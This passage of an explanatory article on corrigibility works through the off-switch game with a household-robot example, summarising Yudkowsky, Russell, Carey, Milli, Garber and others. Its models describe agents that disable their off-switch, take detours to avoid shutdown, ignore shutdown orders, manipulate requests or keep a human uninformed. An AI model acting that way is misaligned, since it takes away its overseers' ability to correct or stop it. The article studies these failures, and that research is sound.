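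Even if refusals to defer are rare, Neth argues that a single one could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI system's plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that recognised such a risk would be much more willing to defer. If it were 99% sure that a plan was worth +10 but saw a 1% chance that it was worth −1,000, it would defer to anyone with an error rate below almost 50%. If the possible loss were only 20, the error rate would have to be below 2%. The danger is therefore greatest when the robot underestimates how bad the outcome could be, which again depends on its prior.

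A designer could also try to avoid the problem by building a robot that assumes people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts that this would work, because an agent needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive each other. Designers could more feasibly avoid building agents that are averse to risk or ambiguity, but this is a drawback if people want agents that share their caution.

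Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an agent will defer. Strong assumptions about the agent and the human allow a proof but may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions apply more widely but prove little. Neth leaves open whether useful assumptions lie between these extremes. The error threshold is a modest candidate, since it guarantees that the robot will defer as long as ε stays below a stated limit. Designers could estimate ε by observing people, but the limit depends on *G* and *L*, which come from the robot's beliefs about what the human values.

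## Wrong models of human values and agents that have finished learning

The error rate at which a robot stops deferring to its owner depends on what it believes the owner values. Those beliefs may be wrong from the start, and even if they are good, the robot becomes more confident in them as it learns. Either way, it can lose the doubt that gave it a reason to leave its off-switch working.

### Too little doubt

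In the standard example, take an owner who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, and let *p* be the probability the robot gives to the clearance being bad. Compared with bypassing her, deferring gains 20 when she stops a harmful clearance and loses 10 when she stops a useful one. It is therefore the better move if

0.9 × 20 × *p* > 0.1 × 10 × (1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. The robot starts at 20%, so it defers. If she lets the clearance go ahead, *p* falls to 2.7%, and the robot wouldn't ask her again about the same papers.

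A robot that starts with *p* at one in a million bypasses her, but it could still learn from her objections. Each one multiplies the odds of a bad clearance by 9, if her mistakes are independent. After five objections *p* is 5.6%, so the robot would leave its switch working, and after six it is 35%, so the robot would stop by itself. She would have to shout or object in some other way, though, because the robot has already disabled the switch.

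If *p* starts at zero, she can't change the robot's mind, because Bayes' rule updates *p* by multiplying it, and zero stays zero. The robot has to treat every objection as one of her mistakes. Designers are unlikely to set *p* to zero on purpose, but they may leave out a possibility, such as papers having sentimental value, which has the same effect. This kind of error is called misspecification, meaning that the agent's built-in model of the person is wrong in a way that no evidence it receives can correct.

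### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a co-author of *Corrigibility*, argues that a capable agent may refuse to defer even if it starts out very uncertain, because it can expect to learn what it needs and then act alone. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) works on assistance games.

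This example adapts the article's, which uses paperclips and staples, to the household robot. Suppose the robot thinks its owner wants her papers either shredded, filed by date or filed by subject. It starts to shred them and she reaches for the switch. The robot rules out shredding and gives each filing method a probability of 50%. Filing the papers the right way is worth 10 to her, and anything else the robot does with them is worth 0. If the robot shuts down, she will file them herself, which is worth 7 because it takes up her evening.

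| Robot's options when she reaches for the switch | Expected worth, by the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Keep shredding | 0 |
| File everything by date | 5 |
| File everything by subject | 5 |
| File half each way | 5 |
| Shut down and leave the papers to her | 7 |
| Prevent the shutdown, find out which system she wants, then use it | 10 |

The first five rows give the argument for deferring. No single plan suits both remaining theories, but the owner knows which is true and can do the job tolerably well, so the robot does better to shut down than to guess. The argument gets stronger as the number of theories grows. With 100 equally likely filing systems, a guess is worth only 0.1, so shutting down would be better even if the owner filed papers very badly.

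The last row is Yudkowsky's objection that the robot can stay on, learn what she wants by asking her or looking through her other files, and then do it better than she could. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a version of this point when they note that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch first and decide later.

The robot doesn't need to have learned anything yet, because it can already predict that staying on will be worth 10. A choice-informed robot leaves its switch working because, when it plans, it considers what a press would teach it. Here that kind of planning works against its owner, because the robot also considers what it could learn with the switch disabled.

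A designer who removes the last option by making the robot believe that it can't find out which theory is true also removes its reason to defer. The robot defers only because it thinks that the owner's behaviour reflects what she wants, and in that case it can learn by watching her. If it thinks that her behaviour reflects nothing about what she wants, a press of the off-switch isn't evidence either, so it acts on the average of its theories, as a fixed-reward agent would.

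For this reason, the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* suggests that people who rely on an agent's uncertainty should think about how much the agent still expects to learn. The post measures this by how far the agent expects its beliefs to change. The household robot with the 10% error rate expects to learn 0.36 bits from its owner's first answer. Once she has approved the clearance, it expects to learn only 0.07 bits from asking again.

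The table leaves out several things that favour shutting down. If the robot has less than a 70% chance of finding the right filing system, its last option is worth less than 7. Overriding the owner may also upset her, which matters to a robot that serves her. And shutdown may not be final. She could repair the robot and restart it with the right instructions, which would make shutting down worth almost 10. But a more capable robot would be less likely to fail at learning. It would also object to a repair that gave it a goal outside its three theories, because it would believe that goal must be wrong.

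Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a perfectly rational human and an AI that share a payoff but may know different things. They prove that if the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, there is an optimal way for the two to play in which the AI never defers to her. She loses nothing because, in their game, the AI uses her information correctly to maximize the payoff they share.

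### Whether the agent would be right

That is also the main reply to Yudkowsky. As long as one of the robot's three theories is true, the owner gets 10 when the robot refuses to shut down and only 7 when it obeys. A comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes such an agent as "aligned but not corrigible", since it would prevent people from shutting it down but they would have no good reason to shut it down.

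But the robot would behave the same way if all three theories were false. For example, the owner might want the pile left as it is, so that filing it either way is worth −20 to her. The robot can't consider this possibility, so every number in its table stays the same, and it can't tell this case from the one in which it is right. It notices that she files her bills by date, becomes almost certain that she wants these papers filed by date too, and prevents her from stopping it.

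Russell replies that absolutely certain and absolutely wrong beliefs should never arise, because they require a prior that gives the truth a probability of zero. An agent with a better prior will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring before it is certain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain.

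Russell also argues that a small error needn't matter much. If people get 99.9% of the utility from an agent's final model of their values that they would get from the true one, they are probably still much better off than they would be by their own efforts. This is true, but the 99.9% measures the error by its results, and a reward function can be nearly correct and still lead to very bad results, as Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example shows. The household robot could be right about every kind of paper except love letters and still destroy the papers its owner cares about most.

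Russell also argues that the robot's last option, staying on to observe, is itself an action, and the owner may object to it, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line. A robot that isn't sure whether she would object has the usual reason to let her decide. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell asks what the problem is. Yudkowsky's concern is what the robot does when it has finished observing. A misspecified robot may also be wrong about what is harmless.

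Yudkowsky does accept that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, so looking for such a rule is progress. But he expects any rule people can currently state to lead to values far from human ones. This claim is much harder to establish, and neither the exchange nor the toy example proves it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* argues that Russell's argument works unless the agent could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's does. On the narrower question of the off-switch, Yudkowsky seems to be right. Many people want an off-switch in case the designers have made a mistake about values. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain protects them only if its uncertainty covers that mistake. Neth's worry about unsuitable priors leads to the same conclusion.

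The argument is weaker against an agent that still has a lot to learn and can learn it only from people who are free to stop it. Uncertainty could be a useful but temporary safeguard in such an agent.

### Carey's games

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes a series of games in which an agent learns from a human's orders but may have a bug in its reward function. The agent can take a safe path, worth 1 to the human, or a risky path, whose worth depends on her preferences. She has one of two equally likely sets of preferences, and only she knows which. The agent's reward function is correct with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it has a sign error that makes the agent treat a disastrous outcome as a very good one. The agent doesn't consider that its reward function might be wrong.

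| Path | Worth if she likes the risky result | Worth if she hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | +1 | +1 |
| Risky path | +2 | −50 |
| Risky path, according to the faulty reward function | +2 | +54 |

The first game has no off-switch. The human orders one of the paths, and the agent decides whether to obey. A working agent obeys, but a faulty one takes the risky path whatever she orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of games, the agent is faulty and the human hates the risky result. The loss of 50 in those games lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so she loses at least 1.05 on average, however well she plays.

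In the second game, she can order the agent to shut down at one point on the risky path. Shutting down is worth 0. The agent treats her order as evidence about her preferences, then decides for itself whether to obey. A faulty agent ignores her, so she still loses 50 in 5% of games.

This agent is uncertain, giving each set of preferences a probability of 50%. But carrying on looks better than shutting down under both, so its choice doesn't depend on which is true. It can't learn from her order either, because by its reward function nobody with either set of preferences would want a shutdown. It concludes that she has made a mistake.

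In Carey's third game, the designer hard-codes the agent to shut down whenever she orders it to, and the agent uses its own judgement for everything else. She can now order the safe path first and then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky path anyway. This earns her 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She could raise her average to 1.45 by choosing the risky path whenever she likes its result.

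The fourth game adds a detour that leads to the same risky result but avoids the point where she can order a shutdown. The agent still can't disobey a shutdown order, but a faulty agent takes the detour so that she never gets to give one. It assumes that she gives a random order less than 1% of the time, but because the detour has no penalty, even this small risk of a mistaken shutdown is enough reason to take it. She again loses 50 in 5% of games.

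The size of her losses depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the bug were present less than about 6% of the time, she could come out ahead on average even without a working off-switch. But however rare the bug is, an agent that has it ignores or avoids her, and those are the cases in which she needs the switch.

None of this contradicts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's utility. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button for cases where assumptions like this one have failed. A wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause the same trouble as the sign error. To be safe against all such mistakes, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which may contain mistakes of their own.

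Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The fourth game shows that such a module isn't enough, because the agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey tries to eliminate that incentive by rewarding the agent for shutting down, with mixed results.

### What blind obedience costs

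If an agent's judgement can be this bad, designers might prefer one that does as people say. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) calculate what designers would lose by making that choice. In their model, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions in each round, and the robot either obeys or chooses another. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as how tidy it leaves a room or how long it takes. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders.

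A robot that always obeys does exactly as well as its owner's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse than this in expectation. Always obeying is the best policy only if the owner never makes a mistake. Full updating benefits the owner in this case, because as the robot learns the weights, its results approach those a perfect human would have achieved, and it obeys her only when her order is the best one available.

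In the long run, the robot gains most from disobeying the people who make the most mistakes. But their orders are also the noisiest evidence about what they want, so the robot takes longer to learn from them. Early on, it may gain less from disobeying an unreliable person than from disobeying a reliable one.

### Missing and surplus features

These results hold only if the robot knows which features matter. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models had too few or too many features, with a human who chose among ten actions. A robot with missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. A robot with extra features obeyed more than one with the correct model. It still did better than a purely obedient robot, and in the long run it gained as much as one with the correct model.

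The household robot shows why missing features make a robot disobedient. Suppose the only feature it knows is how many papers it clears, and its owner tells it to clear half the pile and leave the rest, which is love letters. In the robot's model, she should want the whole pile cleared if she likes clearing and nothing touched if she dislikes it. No weight on this one feature makes clearing half the pile the best choice, so the robot concludes that the order is a mistake and never carries it out.

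If the robot also counts handwritten pages, it can explain the order and has a reason to follow it. Including an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the paper, does less harm than leaving out a relevant one. The extra feature gives the robot more ways to explain her orders, so at first it accepts some that it might otherwise have dismissed, and it learns from later orders that colour doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

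How a robot estimates the weights also affects its obedience. The robots in these simulations used the weights that made the human's orders most probable, without any prior. Such a robot follows the human's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best, as long as its designer allows large enough weights. A robot that starts with a strong prior may refuse. Another advantage of leaving out the prior is that the robot acts the same way even if its designer has misjudged how reliable the human is.

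A household robot that worked like this would stop after a single press from an owner who errs 10% of the time, even if its designer thought the chance of harm was one in a million. It would also stop after a mistaken press, but that is usually less harmful than ignoring a correct one. However, a robot that obeys an order to stop might still prevent her from giving one.

### Checking for a wrong model

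Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that it is missing features. For a trial period, the robot carries out every order. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen to obey. A robot with the right features would nearly always choose to obey. If the robot often wouldn't have, it is probably missing features, and it continues to obey permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement when the trial period ends.

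In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an ordinary learning robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues call the general approach policy mixing, because the robot combines an obedient policy with an independent one.

Carey objects that the check relies on the same model that may be wrong. For example, the robot might be unable to distinguish a better action from a worse one, and so represent both as a single action. If its owner orders the better one every day, the robot sees her choose that single action each time, predicts this perfectly and passes its own test. When the trial period ends, it starts choosing the action itself and always performs the worse version.

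For the household robot, the two actions might be taking papers to the attic and shredding them, if its designer has labelled both as "clearing away". For ten days the owner sends her papers to the attic, and on the eleventh day the robot shreds them. In Carey's most worrying case, the better action is shutting down, so the robot passes the test and then permanently ignores instructions to shut down.

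Despite this objection, the check is still useful because it detects errors that make the robot disagree with its owner's orders, as missing features often do. However, it will miss an error that hides the difference between what she ordered and what the robot would do.

### How much uncertainty to build in

In the simulations described earlier, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the human does best when the robot is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. A designer might try to prevent dangerous overconfidence by making the robot overestimate the noise in the signals it receives about its owner's preferences, but in these simulations the extra doubt leaves the human worse off.

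If its owner errs 10% of the time, the household robot bypasses her when it estimates the chance of harm at below 5.3%, and switches itself off when its estimate is above about 82%. Underestimating the chance of harm can therefore lead it to act without her approval, and overestimating it can lead it to switch itself off unnecessarily.

| True chance that clearing is bad | Chance the robot assumes | What the robot does | Average worth to the owner | Average worth with the correct belief |
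|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Bypasses her | 4 | 6.8 |
| 1% | 20% | Defers | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 90% | Switches itself off | 0 | 6.8 |

The owner loses 2.8 in the first row because the robot has too little doubt, and 0.8 in the second because it has too much and asks when it should have just done the job. In the third row, the robot has so much doubt that it does nothing. Her loss from too much doubt can never exceed the value of the work, because the worst outcome is an idle robot, but her loss from too little doubt has no such limit. If a bad clearance were worth −1,000 instead of −20, a robot that bypassed her in the first row would lose her an average of 192.

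The loss from excess uncertainty also grows with the number of actions. In the earlier example of the study and the attic, a robot that picked a room at random earned an average of 6.5 instead of 8. With eight more rooms like the attic, its average would fall to 5.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that making an agent welcome oversight will get harder as its decisions become more complex.

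Their advice to match the robot's uncertainty to its evidence is compatible with Milli and colleagues' preference for surplus features, because the two concern different kinds of uncertainty. Surplus features let a robot consider more explanations of what its owner does, and her later choices can rule out the wrong ones. A robot that overestimates the noise in her signals gives too little weight to all the evidence she provides, including her presses of the off-switch, so surplus features seem a much safer way to add uncertainty.

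Neither kind of uncertainty helps if the agent's model still leaves out the possibility that matters. Carey's faulty agent would refuse to shut down however unsure it was about which preferences the human had, because it believed that a human with either set of preferences would want it to continue.

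## Repeated tasks, costly questions and private information

The off-switch game assumes that the robot has one task, that asking its owner carries no penalty, and that she knows everything about the task that the robot knows. If any of these assumptions is relaxed, even a robot with a correct model of her values can do better by acting without her.

### When more work is waiting

In the standard example, the robot loses only the chance to clear one room if it is switched off. Suppose it also has later jobs worth a total of *V* to the owner, and pressing the off-switch shuts it down permanently. A fixed-reward agent tries to avoid permanent shutdown to protect its own reward, while a choice-informed robot may try to avoid it because the owner would lose *V*.

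Suppose she presses whenever clearing the room would be bad, without considering the later jobs. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (10 + *V*) + 0.2 × 0 = 8 + 0.8*V*,

and bypassing her is worth 4 + *V*. The two moves have different results only if the papers include something she needs. In that case bypassing her loses 20 and deferring loses *V*, so the robot bypasses her once *V* is above 20.

A few more rooms are enough to make the robot bypass her. Suppose the later jobs are rooms with the same odds, and she judges each one separately. With four rooms left, the three after the current one are worth 19.5 in total, so the robot defers. With five left, the other four are worth 23.6, so it bypasses her. A robot with a long list of rooms would clear them without asking until four were left, then defer.

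An owner makes a mistake if she gives up a robot worth more than 20 to avoid a loss of 20. If she takes the future into account, she presses the off-switch only when the clearance and the later jobs are together worth less than 0. When *V* is below 20, she still stops harmful clearances, so the robot does better by deferring to her. When *V* is above 20, she never presses, so deferring and bypassing are equally good. The robot no longer has an incentive to bypass her, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem implies if *U* includes the later jobs.

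This isn't a very good outcome for her, since she has to put up with a harmful clearance to keep the robot. She does better if she can veto the clearance without switching the robot off. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (10 + *V*) + 0.2 × *V* = 8 + *V*,

which is 4 more than bypassing her, however large *V* is.

| Robot's move | *V* = 10 | *V* = 20 | *V* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the owner | 14 | 24 | 104 |
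| Defer to an owner who considers only this room | 16 | 24 | 88 |
| Defer to an owner who weighs the future | 16 | 24 | 104 |
| Defer to an owner who can veto the clearance | 18 | 28 | 108 |

A veto also makes her mistakes less harmful. If *V* is 100 and she weighs the future but has a 1% chance of hitting the off-switch by accident, deferring is worth about 103, so the robot bypasses her. An accidental veto, by contrast, loses at most one useful clearance. With a veto, the robot therefore tolerates an error rate of up to one third, the same as with a single room, whatever the later jobs are worth.

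The owner still needs a working off-switch in case the later jobs are harmful. A robot that is certain they are worth 100 has no reason to keep the switch working for that purpose. Suppose the robot sees a 10% chance that they are worth −200. Bypassing her is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 74. If the owner takes the future into account, she switches the robot off exactly when the later jobs are harmful, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 104 = 93.6. The robot therefore has a reason to accept lock-out if it is uncertain about the value of both its present task and its future work.

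### A hundred mornings

Garber and colleagues summarise follow-up work on the off-switch game that drops the assumptions of a single round and free feedback. In one extension, the robot can take several different actions over many rounds, and it chooses whether to shut down when told to.

Suppose the household robot has 100 mornings to work. Each morning it can tidy the study, tidy the attic or do nothing, and each job is worth the same to the owner every time. On the first morning it proposes the study, and she tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that tidying the study is worth less than 0 to her. But it still thinks the attic is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20. If it obeys, it gets 0. If it does nothing that morning and proposes the attic the next day, it has an even chance of earning 10 on each of the remaining 99 mornings, which is worth

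0.5 × 99 × 10 = 495.

So it stays on. It doesn't touch the study, but it has refused an instruction to shut down.

The problem arises partly because she has only two replies, "go ahead" and "switch off". Suppose she can also say "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. If she likes the attic job, she will now say "wait" when the robot proposes the study. If she orders it to switch off instead, the robot can infer that she doesn't want the attic tidied either, so it has nothing to gain by staying on. The same inference appears in Jeon and colleagues' "meta-choice", where the robot learns more from a press if the owner could have corrected it in another way. But the robot has only a weak reason to obey, since idling for the remaining mornings is also worth 0.

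If she had only the two replies, a rational owner probably would not have pressed the off-switch on the first morning. Suppose tidying the study is worth −20 to her and tidying the attic +10, and she expects the robot to obey. Switching it off gives her 0. Letting it tidy the study once and then the attic 99 times gives her −20 + 99 × 10 = 970. She should press only if she expects nothing good from either job, and a robot that knows this should obey.

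She might also know that the robot will take "switch off" to mean "not that one". Then pressing on the first morning is rational and gets her 99 × 10 = 990, which is 20 more than before because the study stays untouched. The robot is right to stay on in this case, but the off-switch now only vetoes the current proposal. If she dislikes both jobs, she has to press twice before the robot runs out of proposals.

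The robot's refusal is therefore a failure only if the human and the robot disagree about what pressing the off-switch means. She may mean that the robot should stop for good, while the robot assumes that she has judged only the current proposal. Adding a "wait" reply is easy and makes this misunderstanding much less likely, but it doesn't help if the robot is wrong about when she would use it.

### Approving whole plans

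A designer could turn the 100 mornings back into a single round by having the robot propose a complete plan, including what it will do after each of her possible replies. She would approve or reject the whole plan, and the original theorem would apply if she judged it correctly.

But long plans are hard to judge. Suppose a plan has the same payoffs as the standard example, and each step gives her an independent 2% chance of misjudging the whole plan. At 21 steps, her error rate passes one third, the threshold above which the robot stops deferring to her. The robot would bypass her on the most complicated plans, which are probably the ones people most want to check.

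Asking the human about one small step at a time might keep her error rate low, but small steps aren't always easier to judge. Someone who had to approve each bit that a computer sent over the internet would find every question simple but have no idea what she was allowing. It is also unclear what counts as a step. Making paperclips could be one step in running a business, or thousands of steps that each bend a piece of wire.

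### The price of a question

Small steps also require many questions, each of which takes the owner's time. If the time spent on a question is worth *k*, deferring in the standard example is worth 8 − *k* and bypassing her is worth 4, so asking is better only if *k* is below 4. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the limit falls to 2.8. For a robot that is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, the limit is only 0.2, even if the owner never makes the wrong choice.

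Dividing the work makes this worse. Suppose the room contains 40 boxes, each independently rubbish with probability 0.8 and each worth a fortieth of the original amounts. Each answer is now worth much less, so asking about a box is worthwhile only if the annoyance of the interruption is less than 0.1. But each interruption is as annoying as before. Asking about smaller steps to reduce her mistakes can therefore give the robot a reason not to ask at all.

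A robot that skips a question may still leave its off-switch working. The off-switch game treats these as the same thing, because the owner can press only if the robot defers. At home she might walk past, see what the robot is doing and stop it. Suppose she never makes a mistake and has a probability *m* of noticing in time to prevent any harm. Starting work with a working switch is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − *m*) × (−20) = 4 + 4*m*,

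which is never less than the 4 it would get with the switch disabled. If *m* is one half, the robot asks only if a question costs less than 2, but it has no reason to disable the switch however much a question costs. The cost of asking is a good argument against constant questions, and a much weaker one for expecting the robot to resist shutdown.

### Corrigibility as a matter of degree

An assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would satisfy the strictest definition of corrigibility and be nearly useless. One that acted alone when it was fairly sure, asked when it wasn't, and stopped when told to would be more useful and perhaps safe enough. This suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and looking for a looser standard that still rules out catastrophes. The robot with 100 mornings offers some support for this. When it disobeys an order to switch off, it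 pauses and proposes something else rather than carrying out the plan she rejected.

Other failures are more harmful. When *V* is above 20, the robot bypasses its owner and clears the room without pausing to ask, and one clearance in five destroys something she needs. Whether disobedience is cautious depends on the payoffs, so a looser standard would need a limit on the harm the agent could do, and these examples don't provide one.

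Another objection is that human mistakes and repeated rounds may matter less than misspecification, which extra replies and rounds don't fix. A choice-informed agent also lets its owner correct its beliefs about what she wants, but not necessarily the way it forms those beliefs, and extra replies and rounds don't solve that problem either.

### When the robot knows something the owner doesn't

In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, the AI may also have private information. A random draw fixes the state of the world, and the human and the AI each observe part of it. The AI then acts at once, switches itself off, or waits for the human's decision, as in the original game with a perfectly rational human.

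Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff. In their file deletion game, a person asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI obtains code for the job that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

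| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A person with version 1.0 can't tell which code she is approving. Running the code is worth −1 to her on average, so she presses the off-switch. A person with version 2.0 expects +2 and lets the code run. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

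Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person makes the same choices when it asks her. The average payoff rises to

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4,

which is the best the two can do. The AI bypasses her with legacy code because her presses would stop it only on version 1.0, where it works. If the AI knew that she was about to press, it would want to go ahead, so it fails the test of expecting to agree with her. She hasn't made an error, because pressing is the right choice given what she knows.

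The AI could remedy this by telling her which code it has. She could then run legacy code on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0, and stop the other two combinations, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers.

This follows from a more general result about redundant observations. The AI's observations are redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human's observations reveal. In that case there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. If the human's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, but the result also holds when the human knows little about the papers, as long as the robot knows nothing useful that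 she doesn't.

### Giving people more information

Garber and colleagues show that an AI may defer less as the human learns more, even though it can always defer when she knows at least as much as it does. In their example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. The code is equally likely to be type A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. As before, the AI sees only the type of code.

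| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −0.5 on average for type A and −1 for type B, so she presses the off-switch regardless of what the AI's question reveals about the type. If it is 2, she lets the code run. The AI gets an average of 1 by waiting with either type. Running the code without asking would be worth only 2/3 for type A and 1/3 for type B, so the AI always waits.

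Suppose she can now see the full version number. She still presses on 1.0, where type B would be disastrous, and lets the code run on 2.0. On 1.1 she now lets it run, because that is worth +0.5 on average. If the AI always waited, the payoff would be

(−2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 7/6.

But waiting has become a poor choice for type A. She would stop it on 1.0, where it is worth +1, and allow it on 1.1, where it is worth −2. Running type A at once gets all three results, +1, −2 and +3, which add up to 2, whereas waiting gets only −2 and +3, which add up to 1. The best policy is therefore to run type A without asking and wait with type B, for an average of

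(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4/3.

The extra digit raises her payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the AI now asks her only half the time.

Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less, even if the designer hoped for the opposite. In another of their examples, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the AI sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. It asks her first unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

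Adding communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that always waits if it can't send messages, hardly ever waits if it can choose between two messages, and always waits again if it has enough messages to report everything. In their printed example, always waiting is just as good with two messages, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. Raising one of its payoffs by half breaks the tie and makes the claim hold. They also prove that limiting what the human can tell the AI may reduce its deference.

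This happens because information changes which outcomes the two players can bring about together. In the example with the version numbers, the extra digit lets them run the code in every case except the one worth −5, but only if the AI doesn't ask about type A. The person also learns something when the AI waits. In the file deletion game, the AI asks only about modern code, so a person who is asked knows that the code is modern.

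Real people may not draw such conclusions, so Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the AI's question implies and decides only on what she has seen herself. Giving her more information, or the AI less, can still make the AI defer less. Knowing more can also leave her worse off, which cannot happen in optimal play between fully rational players. An AI serving such a person could have a reason to keep her uninformed, which is more worrying than an AI that sometimes acts without asking.

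All of these AIs bypass the human only when doing so raises her expected payoff. Garber and colleagues still see a problem, because the payoff function may only approximate what she acts on and may omit some of what she cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. The examples show that designers can't assume an AI will defer more just because people know more, but not that informing people usually makes it defer less. Full reporting by the AI is still safe in theory, but it will be hard to achieve if the AI knows far more than a person could read.

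### Shutting down when needed

An agent can also serve a person well by shutting down at the right time without being asked. Carey and Everitt distinguish this from following her instructions, and their definitions allow for a human who has only some of the relevant information.

A human is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given her information, she can expect shutting the agent down to be better than letting it continue. This comparison accounts for what the agent has done and what it will actually do later. She may also request shutdown when it isn't needed. An agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her with an expected utility of at least 0, so a cautious agent can't make itself indispensable.

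An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is cautious, ensures that the human is vigilant, and obeys every request to shut down. It is *shutdown aligned* if it always shuts down in the situations where a vigilant human would have to request it, whether or not she does. Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true.

When *V* = 100, letting the household robot clear a room of important papers is worth −20 + 100 = 80, so shutdown isn't needed. If the owner presses the off-switch anyway and the robot ignores her, it is disobedient but still shutdown aligned.

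Carey and Everitt prove that an agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if four conditions hold:

- It knows the human's values by the time it decides whether to shut down.
- Its decision settles whether it shuts down.
- The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
- It knows everything the human has observed that affects her request.

An agent that meets these demanding conditions hardly needs instructions. The first condition removes the uncertainty about the human's values that made the robot defer in the off-switch game. The last removes the human's private information, and in Garber and colleagues' game, an AI that knows everything the human knows never has to ask her.

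They also prove that a shutdown aligned agent will obey, at least in situations that actually arise, if it meets some further conditions. It must be cautious, control its own shutdown and not shut down in every case. Whenever its policy could lead to a request for shutdown or a lapse in her vigilance, it must also think that shutting down might be the better choice. An agent that knows her values and everything she has seen will often be sure that it should continue, so the two sets of conditions are hard to satisfy together. Carey and Everitt accept that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

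One example shows how an assistance-game agent can do harm without intending any. A person wants one of three things, and the agent can leave her alone or manipulate her so that her request shifts to the next option on the list. If the agent knows about the shift, it can work out what she wants from her request, and it does slightly better by manipulating her. If its model of the manipulation is wrong, it gives her the wrong thing, and her expected utility is −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing what she says gives her +2/3 under either model.

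For this reason, they argue that obedience protects people in a way that shutdown alignment doesn't. Their test is whether the human would still do at least as well as with a shutdown if her values and behaviour changed. They prove that an agent passes this test for every change that leaves her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. This requires constant supervision, which brings back the problem of costly questions.

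### More than one agent

Two agents that would each defer when alone may not defer when they act together. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. Each system can act immediately, defer to its own government or shut itself off. The table gives the payoff to one system, and the other faces the same choices.

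| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Shut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system defers when the other is off, because waiting is then better than acting. If both are on and both wait, neither gains by changing only its own move. The same is true if both act, because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Each may therefore act because it expects the other to, even though both would prefer that both wait.

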